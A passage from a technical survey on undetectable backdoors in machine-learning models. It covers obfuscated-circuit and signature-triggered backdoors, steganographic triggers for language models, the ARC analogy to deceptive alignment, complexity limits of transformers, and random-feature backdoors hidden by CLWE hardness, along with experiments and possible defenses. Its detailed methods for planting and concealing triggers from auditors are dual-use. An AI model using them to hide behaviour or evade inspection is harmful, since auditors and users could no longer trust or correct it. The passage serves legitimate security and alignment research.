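| g with x* | f* with x* | Only the stored bit changes, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which value is correct. This follows from one-way functions. |

The last step also requires the obfuscator to be fast. If a defender could tell g from f*, then someone with only x* and the punctured key could store a guessed bit in the program, obfuscate it, and use the defender's verdict to learn whether the guess was right. This would break the pseudorandom function only if the whole procedure, including obfuscation, runs in polynomial time.

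Each of the three steps adds at most a negligible advantage for the defender, so no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, because the backdoor is so rare.

The proof here depends on the original function being pseudorandom, which would make it useless as a classifier. Relearning uses only the suspect model's outputs, so it works even on an obfuscated circuit if the clean function belongs to an efficiently learnable class. Obfuscation therefore protects a backdoor in this game only if the clean model's outputs are hard to predict from examples.

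A loan classifier looks safer in this respect because it was originally learned from examples, but retraining rarely reproduces a large network exactly. If the copy disagrees with the original on 2 percent of ordinary applications, the defender will raise false alarms on about that many. The theorem rules out a single efficient defense for the whole class, but some defense might still catch a backdoor in a useful classifier.

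### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) study backdoors in useful models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their auditor has every weight but no suspicious input, and must decide whether the model is backdoored. They assume an honest company trains a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and converts the result back into a network. The conversion to a circuit keeps k binary digits of each input value. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, this changes its output by at most L/2^k, or about 0.001 for L = 1,000 and k = 20.

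A dishonest company does the same but adds a check to the program just before obfuscating it. The check reads the low-order digits of the input as a seed and a signature. It passes if the signature is valid for the high-order digits and a pseudorandom generator maps the seed to a string r stored in the program. When the check passes, the model outputs whatever value the company has chosen. To be able to pass it, the company picks a secret seed s and stores the generator's output on s as r.

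The intermediate program in this proof stores a truly random string r of 2λ bits, where λ is the seed length. The generator has at most 2^λ possible outputs, so r is one of them with probability at most 2^-λ. If r is not an output, the check never passes and the program behaves exactly like the clean one, so iO makes their obfuscated versions computationally indistinguishable. Replacing the random r with the generator's output on s is also undetectable by any efficient test, because the generator is pseudorandom.

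Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a logical formula would not be an adequate substitute for the generator. A company using this design would store a formula, make its solution the trigger, and rely on auditors being unable to tell whether a solution exists. This problem is presumed hard only in the sense that no efficient algorithm solves it for every formula, so the stored formula might be an easy one. The generator is hard to invert on random seeds, which is what a backdoor requires.

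The signature again keeps others from reusing the backdoor. Anyone who intercepts a triggered input learns the seed s, which is the same in every triggered input, but they would still need a new signature for a new application. With suitable settings, the company can bring the output arbitrarily close to its chosen value by making arbitrarily small changes to each input value.

Text has no low-order digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function that can hide a code in any prompt and recover it. They don't construct one, but they suggest encoding 0 as a correctly spelled word and 1 as a common typo. A 128-bit seed would then need at least 128 words, about half of them misspelled, so a practical attack would need a subtler scheme. The delivered model contains both an honest and a malicious language model, and the malicious one answers when the seed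 appears. This version has no signature, so anyone who sees a triggered prompt can reuse its code.

These triggers can be disrupted in the input even if the backdoor is undetectable in the weights. Adding random noise to an input would scramble its low-order digits, and a second language model could correct a prompt's spelling. Kalavasis and colleagues mention both defenses but expect that modified attacks could bypass them.

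Bogdanov and colleagues point out a more basic objection, which is that even the honest models in this result must contain obfuscated circuits, making them less natural than ordinary networks. This is serious because undetectability is always relative to an honest training procedure. A bank that expects an ordinary trained network would probably see at once that it had received something else, and could refuse to buy it even without being able to tell whether it had a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues also consider iO far from practical, as does *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026).

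Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models. Readable weights can expose trade secrets and training data, and Microsoft already ships Office as machine code without the source. This makes their assumption more plausible, but the theorem still doesn't cover networks that come straight from training. The result is best read as a warning to buyers that if they accept obfuscated models, access to the weights no longer protects them from a dishonest trainer.

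Much less is settled for ordinary networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether white-box undetectable backdoors are possible in general models. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that every training procedure allows them. For example, if a procedure always produces the same weights from the same data, an auditor with the data can repeat the training and compare the weights.

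### Models that nobody sabotaged

Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), partly with deceptive alignment in mind. This is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training to get the chance to behave uncooperatively later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a system to a backdoored model, in effect treating the training process as the attacker. The original function f corresponds to a model that cooperates everywhere, f* to the deceptive model, the distribution D to the training data, and the trigger to an input with clues that training is over.

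The analogy seems at first to favor the defender. Training would correct a deceptive model that misbehaved often, so ARC argues that the misbehavior must be rare compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, assuming that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A defender with unlimited time wins the game when misbehavior is this rare.

But the trigger here depends on the model's reasoning about its situation rather than on chance, so a retrained model might reason its way to the same misbehavior. ARC adds that other methods of smoothing out a model's peculiarities might even favor deception, if goal-directed reasoning is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

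This flaw undermines the game's positive results much more than it undermines the obfuscation theorem, where the attacker beats efficient defenders despite the handicap of a random trigger. The theorem's weakness as a model of deceptive alignment is that someone has to do the obfuscating. ARC thinks it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. Bogdanov and colleagues give a reason to agree, which is that cryptographic constructions are rigid, small changes can destroy their security, and most of them rely on exact arithmetic that is hard to express in a model trained on noisy data. Their backdoor shows that a network can contain a cryptographically hard problem without anyone designing it, but the hardness comes from a fixed layer of random numbers and not from anything the network learned.

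Christiano and colleagues reply that a trained network may be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers who reverse engineer networks still don't understand most of their workings, so a harmful mechanism could stay hidden without any cryptography. That is plausible, but the theorem does little to support it. If iO is secure, no efficient method can ever tell the obfuscated programs apart, whereas better methods than those tried so far may work on a network that people find hard to read.

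A developer also has a record of how the model was made, which the defender in the game lacks. Anyone with the key K could catch the backdoor by computing the true value at x* and comparing it with the model's output. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, calls this a silver lining and recommends examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when the behavior appears. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because K is a short string that settles the question in one calculation, and nobody knows which part of a long training record, if any, would do the same for a deceptive model.

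Proof that training was honest would not be enough either. Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, describe cryptographic proofs that a trainer followed an agreed procedure with random numbers from a trusted source. Such proofs could stop a company from inserting a signature check, but they aren't yet efficient enough for large models. They also don't protect against poisoned data, or against deceptive alignment, which by definition arises when everyone follows the procedure.

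ARC proposes several changes that would bring the game closer to this case. The rules could require that the original function be learned from a dataset, or limit the attacker's computing power. They could also let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another change would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can keep a record of training. ARC thinks this might make efficient detection possible even in the worst case, but nobody has proved it.

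## Shallow circuits and transformers

The theorem about obfuscated programs puts no limit on a model's depth, the number of steps between its input and its output. Ordinary neural networks have a fixed number of layers, but this mostly doesn't rule out cryptography. A constant-depth circuit can compute a pseudorandom function if it can take majority votes, and an even weaker circuit can check a signature. Nobody knows, however, whether a shallow model can also hide a trigger from an auditor who is examining the triggering input.

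Complexity theorists classify shallow circuits by their depth and the gates they allow. Every class below also limits the number of gates to a polynomial in the input length n.

| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant, however long the input | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs |
| AC0[p] | Constant | The same, plus gates that test whether the number of ones they receive is divisible by a fixed prime p |
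| TC0 | Constant | AC0's gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 |
| NC1 | Proportional to log n | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs |

Each class contains the ones above it. Most theorists believe NC1 is strictly larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes.

The pseudorandom functions described so far are strong, meaning they look random even to someone who chooses the inputs. A weak pseudorandom function only has to look random on randomly chosen inputs. An auditor with the weights can run the model on any input, so a weak pseudorandom function may not stop the auditor from relearning the model.

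### Constant depth with counting gates

A proof that some kind of circuit is weak can also provide a way to break cryptography that uses those circuits. In *Natural Proofs* (1999), Razborov and Rudich examined existing proofs that small circuits cannot compute some particular function. Except for proofs about circuits without NOT gates, every proof they surveyed yielded a test on a function's truth table, the list of its 2^n outputs. The test runs in time polynomial in the length of the table. A sizable share of all functions pass it, but no function that small circuits of the given kind compute does. The test can therefore distinguish a random function from a function in the class, so it breaks any strong pseudorandom function in the class.

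AC0[p] has a test of this kind. Smolensky showed in 1987 that some low-degree polynomial, with arithmetic modulo 3, agrees with any small AC0[3] circuit on most inputs, but that no such polynomial closely approximates parity. Razborov and Rudich turned his argument into a test that computes the rank of a matrix. For every function f, either f or the product of f and parity passes the test, so at least half of all functions pass.

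An attacker needs only a small part of a function's truth table, which has 2^100 rows for a 100-bit function. The attacker fixes all but m of the input bits and tries all 2^m settings of those m bits. The test detects circuits of up to 2^(m^μ) gates, where μ is a positive constant that depends on the depth, so m can be as small as a fixed power of log n. The attack then takes quasi-polynomial time, or n raised to a power of log n.

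*Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) turned the test into a learning algorithm. The algorithm queries an unknown function f and uses it to build a pseudorandom generator. Each output bit of the generator is f applied to a different selection of bits from a short seed. Nisan and Wigderson had proved that this generator is secure if f is hard for small circuits, by showing how to convert any successful attack on the generator into a small circuit that approximates f. Here f is easy, so the generator's output is the truth table of another easy function, which the test distinguishes from random. This is a successful attack, and the conversion turns it into a circuit that agrees with f on all but a 1/poly(n) fraction of uniformly random inputs.

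This is of limited use to an auditor, because at n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, or about 10^30 steps, and loan applications are not uniformly random strings. A learner that chooses its own queries may hit more of the inputs on which a backdoored model misbehaves than random sampling would, so the backdoor's rarity gives it less protection.

A polynomial-time learner for AC0[2], the class with parity gates, probably doesn't exist. *Strong Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[2] in the Bounded-Query Setting* (Ball, Ducros and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction by Viola that hashes the input down to a power of log n bits and applies a pseudorandom function from TC0 to the result. On so few bits, a constant-depth circuit can compute majority using only AND, OR and NOT gates. If factoring resists subexponential attacks, the construction resists quasi-polynomial ones. This is consistent with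 the attack above, which can use a higher power of log n in its exponent.

Stronger security than that is only conjectured. Ball and colleagues propose a function that scrambles the input with a secret matrix and a secret vector, splits the result into blocks, computes an OR of ANDs in each block, and outputs the parity of those ORs. Without the vector, the all-zeros input would have a known output. The final parity keeps the function from correlating noticeably with the parity of any set of input bits, a correlation that an attacker could detect with a few chosen queries. They conjecture that the function withstands subexponential-time attackers who make at most a fixed quasi-polynomial number of queries.

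Such candidates warrant caution. Akavia and colleagues proposed a weak pseudorandom function of similar design in 2014, and Bogdanov and Rosen broke it in quasi-polynomial time three years later. Boyle, Couteau and colleagues, in *Low-Complexity Weak Pseudorandom Functions in AC0[MOD2]* repaired it by adding a layer of OR gates. They also proposed a weak candidate that is a parity of ANDs, and conjectured that no circuit of size 2^(n^(1/8)) can predict it noticeably better than chance. The conjecture is informative only for very long inputs, since at input length n = 1,000 the size bound is about 5.

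Slightly deeper circuits can compute pseudorandom functions based on a better-studied assumption. *Pseudorandom functions in almost constant depth from low noise LPN* (Yu and Steinberger, 2016) uses learning parity with noise (LPN), a version of learning with errors that has single bits instead of larger numbers. The circuits use AND, OR and parity gates, and their depth can grow as slowly as log log log n, which is about 2 for a million-bit input.

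### Constant depth with majority gates

A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can multiply a list of numbers. *Number theoretic constructions of efficient pseudo random functions* (Naor and Reingold, 2004) uses this to construct a pseudorandom function that such a circuit can compute. The function's key contains a number g and secret exponents a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. Its value at an input x is g raised to the product of a₀ and every aᵢ for which the bit xᵢ is 1, all in modular arithmetic. The circuit multiplies the selected exponents and then multiplies stored powers of g. A model could keep those powers in its weights, because the key never changes.

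This is a strong pseudorandom function if the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm given g^a and g^b can tell g^(ab) from a random power of g. A variant is secure if factoring is hard. So under assumptions cryptographers have used for decades, no efficient algorithm can learn TC0, even if it can choose which inputs to query.

Shor's quantum algorithm breaks both assumptions. In 2012, Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen found a replacement called learning with rounding, which substitutes deterministic rounding for the random errors in learning with errors (LWE). Their TC0 version requires ring-LWE, which uses structured lattices, and errors extremely small compared with the modulus, according to *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, 2026). The quantum attack that Anthropic shared in November 2026 works on some structured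 lattices, so general lattices seem a safer foundation.

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) provides that foundation for a weak pseudorandom function in TC0. Each input is a matrix of numbers modulo a prime q, and the key is a vector. The circuit multiplies the matrix by the key, mixes the resulting numbers in a fixed way, divides them by q, rounds down, and adds them up modulo q. Rounding discards information, which replaces the random errors used in LWE. Anyone who could efficiently tell the outputs from random ones, given any polynomial number of random examples, could use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of standard problems on general lattices.

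A ReLU network with two hidden layers can also compute Qian's function, so under the same assumption no efficient algorithm can learn such networks from random examples, even if every label is correct. An auditor who chooses inputs might still succeed. Qian cites an earlier theorem by Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram that rules out efficient learning from chosen inputs for TC0 as a whole, but it assumes that ring-LWE is hard for quantum computers.

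### Logarithmic depth

Kearns and Valiant proved in 1994 that logarithmic-depth circuits are not efficiently PAC learnable if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can compute an exponent d such that raising x³ to the power d gives x modulo N. A circuit with d built in can then take y = x³ and the powers y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on as input, and output one bit of x. Logarithmic depth is enough because the circuit only has to multiply together the powers that match the 1s in d's binary form.

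Anyone can make labelled examples for this circuit without knowing d, by picking x and cubing it. A learner trained on these examples could predict the bits of x for a new y, and so compute cube roots. If cube roots are hard to compute, no such learner exists.

Ding and colleagues build strong pseudorandom functions in NC1 from LWE with much larger errors than ring-LWE allowed, from LPN, and from a weaker form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption. The tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali is too deep for NC1 because each level needs the seed from the level above. Ding and colleagues shorten the seeds at each step to the square root of their previous length. Each step is then half as deep as the one before, so the total depth is less than twice that of the first step (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …). The seeds near the bottom are too short to resist a determined attacker on their own, so the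 last part of the security proof uses an argument that holds regardless of the attacker's computing power. The LPN version matters for auditors because it would keep logarithmic-depth models hard to relearn even if lattice cryptography were broken.

### Signature checks need less depth

A model only needs to verify signatures. Verification takes four layers with certain lattice-based schemes, and a circuit of depth two is enough for any scheme if the signer runs the verification circuit in advance and attaches a transcript of the value on every wire to the signature. The model then checks that each gate's output matches its inputs, which takes a few small conditions per gate and one large AND over all of them. The transcript doesn't make forgery easier, because any valid transcript contains a valid signature.

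The transcript makes the trigger much longer, so this works only for models with long inputs. But it means a class too weak to contain a strong pseudorandom function, such as AC0, can still contain black-box undetectable backdoors. An auditor with the weights can find the check and run it, as in a deeper network.

Designing a defense can also be hard at low depth. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers the problem of modifying a model so that it keeps its answers on a list of harmless prompts and leaks nothing on any prompt up to a given length. Deciding whether such a modification exists is hard in the worst case, even for constant-depth threshold circuits built around a depth-two formula, though it may be much easier for particular models.

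### Hard to learn, but perhaps not hard to defend

If a class contains a strong pseudorandom function, no efficient algorithm can learn the class from the function's values alone. A defender in Christiano and colleagues' game also has the model's file and the suspicious input. Their class of random-looking functions with one special input each is defendable because the special input is written in the file. The attacker must therefore change one value and also hide where it changed.

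Obfuscation can hide a backdoor in an unrestricted circuit. The same argument would work for polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth (NC1) only if the obfuscated programs also had logarithmic depth, which the theorem doesn't establish. Christiano and colleagues therefore leave open whether NC1 is efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. No answer seems to have appeared by late 2026. A positive answer would give them the natural example they want of a class that is defendable but not learnable.

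A negative answer might not need obfuscation. ARC mentions that a private puncturable pseudorandom function might be enough. A punctured key for such a function does not reveal where it was punctured. The attacker could put a punctured key in both models, with the puncture at the trigger in the backdoored model and at an unrelated point in the original. Given the key and an input, the defender would have no efficient way to tell whether the key was punctured at that input. If a logarithmic-depth circuit could evaluate such a function, the class would probably be undefendable.

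### A trigger that no single gate reveals

NC1 circuits compute the same functions as Boolean formulas of polynomial size, so a defense could read the formula instead of relearning the function. One obvious defense records the zeros and ones that reach each gate and rejects the input if some gate receives a combination that random inputs almost never produce. Christiano and colleagues credit Thomas Read with a formula that defeats this defense.

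The honest function f outputs 1 when the last two bits, xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, are both 1. Read's formula builds its answer in steps. It starts with g₁ = x₁, and for each k from 2 to n − 1 it computes

gₖ = (gₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ.

The backdoored function f* outputs the last of these values, gₙ₋₁.

If xₙ is 1, each gₖ equals xₖ, so the output is xₙ₋₁, as in f. If xₙ is 0, the inner AND is 0 and gₖ becomes gₖ₋₁ AND xₖ. The output is 1 only if all the bits from x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are 1, whereas f outputs 0. The two functions therefore disagree only on 11…10, one of the 2^n inputs. For example, with n = 4 and the input 1110, g₁, g₂ and g₃ are all 1, so the output is 1, while f outputs 0.

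Each step uses three gates, and none of them receives anything unusual on the trigger:

| Gate at step k | What it receives on the trigger | How often random inputs produce this |
|---|---|---|
| xₙ AND xₖ | 0 and 1 | 1/4 |
| gₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ) | 1 and 0 | 1/8 + 2^-k |
| The result of the OR, AND xₖ | 1 and 1 | 1/4 + 2^-(k+1) |

The disguise works because the OR gate receives the same pair of inputs, 1 and 0, on the trigger and in a much more common case. On the trigger, it receives them because xₙ is 0 and all the earlier bits are 1, which is very rare for large k. It also receives them whenever xₙ and xₖ₋₁ are 1 and xₖ is 0, which happens on an eighth of all inputs.

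Checking pairs of gates would expose this particular formula. The common explanation requires xₖ to be 0 at step k and 1 at step k + 1, so it can't explain both OR gates receiving 1 and 0. Only the rare explanation can, and it applies to one random input in 2^99 for the last two OR gates of a 100-bit formula. An attacker could presumably design a formula whose irregularity appears only in larger groups of gates, and the number of groups to check grows quickly with group size.

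Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before examining it. The distributive law turns f* into (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁), and the first bracket is 1 on only one in 2^(n−1) inputs, which makes the trigger easy to spot. It is less clear how a defender would find the right rewriting for an arbitrary formula. Even deciding whether two formulas compute the same function is coNP-complete, so probably no efficient procedure can simplify every formula enough to reveal a trigger.

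### Where transformers fit

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, passes a text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network processes the result. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass falls within TC0 if the model's numbers have about log n bits of precision for a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words). Weighted averages require adding, multiplying and dividing many short numbers, which constant-depth circuits of majority gates can do, and the fixed number of layers keeps the total depth constant.

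If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a transformer can't evaluate every Boolean formula in one pass. This doesn't help an auditor much, because TC0 is large enough to contain strong pseudorandom functions and signature checks. But the theorem placing transformers in TC0 only gives an upper limit on what they can compute, so it doesn't show that a transformer of practical size can compute any given function in TC0.

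A model that writes out its reasoning can go beyond TC0. It reads each token it has written before producing the next, so the depth of the computation grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. In computing power, such a model belongs with the unrestricted networks. An auditor can read its written steps, but not a check that the model completes within a single pass.

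In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks from transformer components, and Kaneko notes that they wrote these checks directly into the weights. An attacker who could only poison training labels could not have planted a check that is hard to learn, because the model would have had to learn it during training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules with secret keys. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success at installing the rule and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. When the key was random, so that recovering the rule meant solving a learning-with-rounding problem, both stayed at chance. A model of that size could probably compute the second rule if someone set its weights by hand, so the obstacle is training rather than depth. Kaneko's argument doesn't apply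 to attackers who edit the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training.

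## Networks with random features

The attacks on unrestricted networks add a program to the model, but an attacker can also leave the training program unchanged and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is enough to plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a network whose first layer is random and stays fixed. Such networks have a single hidden layer and, unlike obfuscated circuits, people train them for ordinary reasons.

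### A random first layer that stays fixed

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the method, called random Fourier features, in 2007. The network takes an input x with D coordinates and computes m features from it. Feature i is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a list of D independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Training leaves gᵢ and bᵢ alone and chooses only one weight wᵢ per feature. The classifier is

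h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)).

Choosing the weights is fast because the problem is linear, yet the classifier can follow curved boundaries. Averaged over the random draws, the product φ(x)φ(y) equals ½·exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y. This function is a measure of similarity called the Gaussian kernel. With enough features, the network therefore classifies a new input roughly by comparing it with the training examples, and nearby examples count far more. The kernel falls to 17 percent of its maximum at a distance of 0.3, and to about three billionths of its maximum at a distance of 1.

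### A shift that flips every feature

The backdoor's key is a secret vector s, and its owner activates the backdoor by adding s to an input. Suppose the attacker picks every gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is a whole number plus one half. A cosine repeats when its angle grows by 2π and changes sign when its angle grows by π, so

φᵢ(x + s) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, s⟩) = −φᵢ(x).

For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 and ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is 2.5, adding s to x changes the feature from cos(2π × 0.1), about 0.81, to cos(2π × 2.6), about −0.81. Since every feature changes sign, the weighted sum does too, and the decision flips. This works for any weights, so the attacker can train the final layer honestly, on the client's own data and by any method, including methods designed to make linear classifiers robust.

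The products only have to be close to half-integers. If each product is off by at most τ, each feature is off by at most 2πτ. If the weight vector has Euclidean norm 1, the weighted sum of the m features is off by at most 2πτ√m, and the decision still flips as long as the original sum was farther from zero than that. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues assume that the original sum is always at least some inverse polynomial in m away from zero, and they choose τ small enough to keep the error below that distance.

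The key has length 2√d and changes d of the D coordinates, where d can be the square root of D, the cube root or any other fixed root. For an input with a million coordinates, a cube-root key changes 100 of them by about 2 each. Collins and colleagues point out that the shifted input must still be meaningful to the model, so such a change suits an image better than a loan application.

The lecture notes of Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant that uses whole numbers instead of half-integers. Adding the key to an input then leaves every feature unchanged, so whoever holds the key can alter the input substantially without affecting the decision.

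### Recognizing the tampering means solving CLWE

Honestly sampled vectors gᵢ form a round cloud of random points. The attacker's vectors lie in thin parallel layers, perpendicular to s and spaced 1/(2√d) apart, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In directions perpendicular to s, they are distributed exactly like the honestly sampled vectors.

Anyone who knows s can reveal the layers by computing the products ⟨gᵢ, s⟩. Without s, the layers are hard to detect because they are so close together that they barely affect the cloud's overall shape. When d is 10, they are 0.16 apart, and the variance along s differs by less than 10^-300 from 1, its value without a backdoor. Spectral methods, which look for directions with unusual variance and have exposed other backdoors, therefore find nothing.

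To rule out every other efficient method, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues rely on continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A CLWE sample is a pair (y, z), where y is an honest random vector and z is the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩ plus a small error. The task is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is simply random. An auditor who could recognize a backdoored network would make this task easy:

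1. Collect many pairs and keep the ones with z close to one half. If the pairs depend on a secret s, the remaining vectors y form pancakes. If z is random, they form an honest cloud.
2. Extend each y to D coordinates with honest random numbers, use the results as the first layer of a network, and train the final layer as usual.
3. Give the network to the auditor, whose verdict answers the CLWE question.

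Every step is efficient, and the auditor may also see the training data. Bruna and coauthors proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in any lattice, including the hardest ones. The backdoor is therefore undetectable if at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. Collins and colleagues also cite a 2022 reduction from ordinary LWE, which allows the result to assume hardness for classical computers instead.

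### Who draws the random numbers

An attacker can disguise a tampered first layer because an honest one is drawn from a simple, known distribution. The attacker only has to imitate that distribution, and training doesn't change the layer afterward. In most networks, training changes the first layer too, which makes an honest one much harder to imitate.

The attacker also has to control the random numbers. Seeing them doesn't help the client, because a dishonest company can hand over the tampered vectors and claim that a random number generator produced them. Even a cryptographic proof of honest training would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

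A client can prevent the attack by supplying the numbers. For a given shift as long as the key, an honest gᵢ gives a product within 0.1 of a half-integer about one time in five. The chance that 1,200 honest vectors all do so is 0.2^1200, or about 10^-839. When there are many more features than input coordinates, even a search over all shifts of reasonable size would almost certainly fail, so the client's first layer contains no key. Training doesn't change this layer, so the client can easily check that the company used it by comparing it with the numbers supplied. The client can then retrain the final layer if the company's weights look suspicious.

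Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues mention two alternatives. The company could prove that it sampled the numbers correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. These measures suit a client who needs only computing power, but they are much less useful to one who relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train the model.

The key is also easy to steal. Its owner adds the same s every time, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find s and use it on any other input. The signature-based backdoor doesn't have this weakness. A bank that obtained both versions of an input could also compute the products of s with the first layer, and finding 1,200 near half-integers would be practically conclusive proof of tampering. Collins and colleagues add that repeated use of s might leave a pattern in the bank's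 logs.

### The version with ReLU features

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues sketch a second construction with features of the form max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩). The classifier averages these features and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold. The attacker slightly increases the variance of the vectors gᵢ along a secret direction v, from 1 to 1 + θ. The direction v is a unit vector with only k nonzero coordinates.

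To activate the backdoor, its owner adds λv to the input. If Z is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of max(0, Z) is σ/√(2π), which grows with σ. For an input of length 1 that is roughly perpendicular to v, the shift raises the average from about 0.40 to √(1 + λ²(1 + θ))/√(2π), which is about 1.20 when θ = 1 and λ = 2. Because the shift raises the average, the trigger can only change a no to a yes.

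Detecting the stretch is a form of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction that involves few coordinates and has unusually high variance. If the network has as many features as input coordinates, some directions in an honestly generated first layer will have a measured variance of nearly 4 by chance, so a direction with a true variance of 2 may not stand out. Checking every set of k coordinates would expose it, but there are too many sets to try.

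The evidence that no efficient method works comes from the planted clique problem. In a random graph, each pair of n points has an even chance of being linked, and all the points in some secret group may also have been linked to one another. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this was done if the group is much smaller than √n, and researchers have shown how to turn this problem into sparse PCA. Planted clique is a weaker foundation than lattice problems because its difficulty on typical random graphs has no known connection to worst-case problems, and an exhaustive search over small groups of points solves it in roughly n^(log n) steps.

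| | Cosine features | ReLU features |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the random weights | Products with the key fall near half-integers | Extra variance in one sparse direction |
| Effect of the trigger | Flips the decision either way | Turns a no into a yes |
| Problem an auditor must solve | CLWE | Sparse PCA |
| Why it seems hard | Worst-case lattice problems | Planted clique |

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues state their result for θ up to a constant, but an attacker with a very sparse secret must use a smaller θ to avoid detection. Each of the k affected coordinates has a variance of about 1 + θ/k, and an auditor can measure the variance of the weights attached to every coordinate. With m = 10,000 features, the standard error is about 0.014. If k = 10 and θ = 1, ten coordinates have a variance near 1.1, which is seven standard errors above 1. To avoid this, the attacker needs a θ of around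 k/√m, or 0.1 in this case. The construction requires λ to exceed 1/θ, so the owner would have to move an input of length 1 by more than 10.

The classifier is hardly useful. The average of many honest ReLU features is close to the input's length divided by √(2π), so the network does little more than measure length. Anyone can raise the average from 0.40 to 1.20 by tripling an input of length 1, which moves the input by a distance of 2, the same distance as the secret shift in the example. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues didn't try to optimize this construction. They offer it as a sign that their approach isn't limited to cosines.

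### The construction in code

van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, implemented both versions and reported no loss of accuracy. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues published more detailed measurements of the cosine version, which they built with two ordinary Python libraries, numpy and scipy.

The main experiment used 64 input coordinates, a key that changed 10 of them, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored network classified 68.8 percent of inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean network. Adding the key flipped 86.9 percent of decisions, while adding a random fake key flipped 48.9 percent.

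By the theorem, the flip rate should be nearly 100 percent. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to their choice of τ, which let the products differ from half-integers by up to 1/d, or 0.1. Reducing this tolerance to 1/d³, or 0.001, raised the flip rate to at least 99.8 percent in every setting they tried. The simplest way to draw such vectors is to generate honest ones and discard those whose products fall outside the tolerance, but for the longer keys this takes between 10 million and 100 million attempts. They instead used an exact formula that first picks a layer and then a point within it.

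None of their statistical tests found a significant difference between backdoored and clean networks, in weights or decisions. The keys tested changed between 5 and 40 coordinates of inputs that had 64 to 128 coordinates. But passing these tests is only weak evidence of undetectability. The tests on the weights compared individual numbers with a normal distribution and looked for directions of unusual variance, and Gaussian pancakes match an honest cloud almost perfectly in both respects, even when d is small. Pairs of clean networks also passed, which suggests that false alarms are rare but doesn't show that the tests could catch a backdoor.

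The experiments were also too small to test the cryptography. CLWE becomes hard as d grows, and nothing guarantees that a key with 5 to 40 coordinates is safe from existing lattice algorithms. Collins and colleagues say they chose these sizes for convenience and didn't check them against any known hardness threshold.

Collins and colleagues varied the share of coordinates that the key changes, expecting a larger share to make the backdoor easier to detect, but found no such trend. In the 2022 proof, however, the difficulty of detection comes from the d coordinates that the key changes, and the others are honest padding. An informative test would therefore run the best available lattice attacks on longer and longer keys. Collins and colleagues also left open whether an auditor who adapts each query to earlier answers could do better, and whether the backdoor survives further training.

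### What the key is worth

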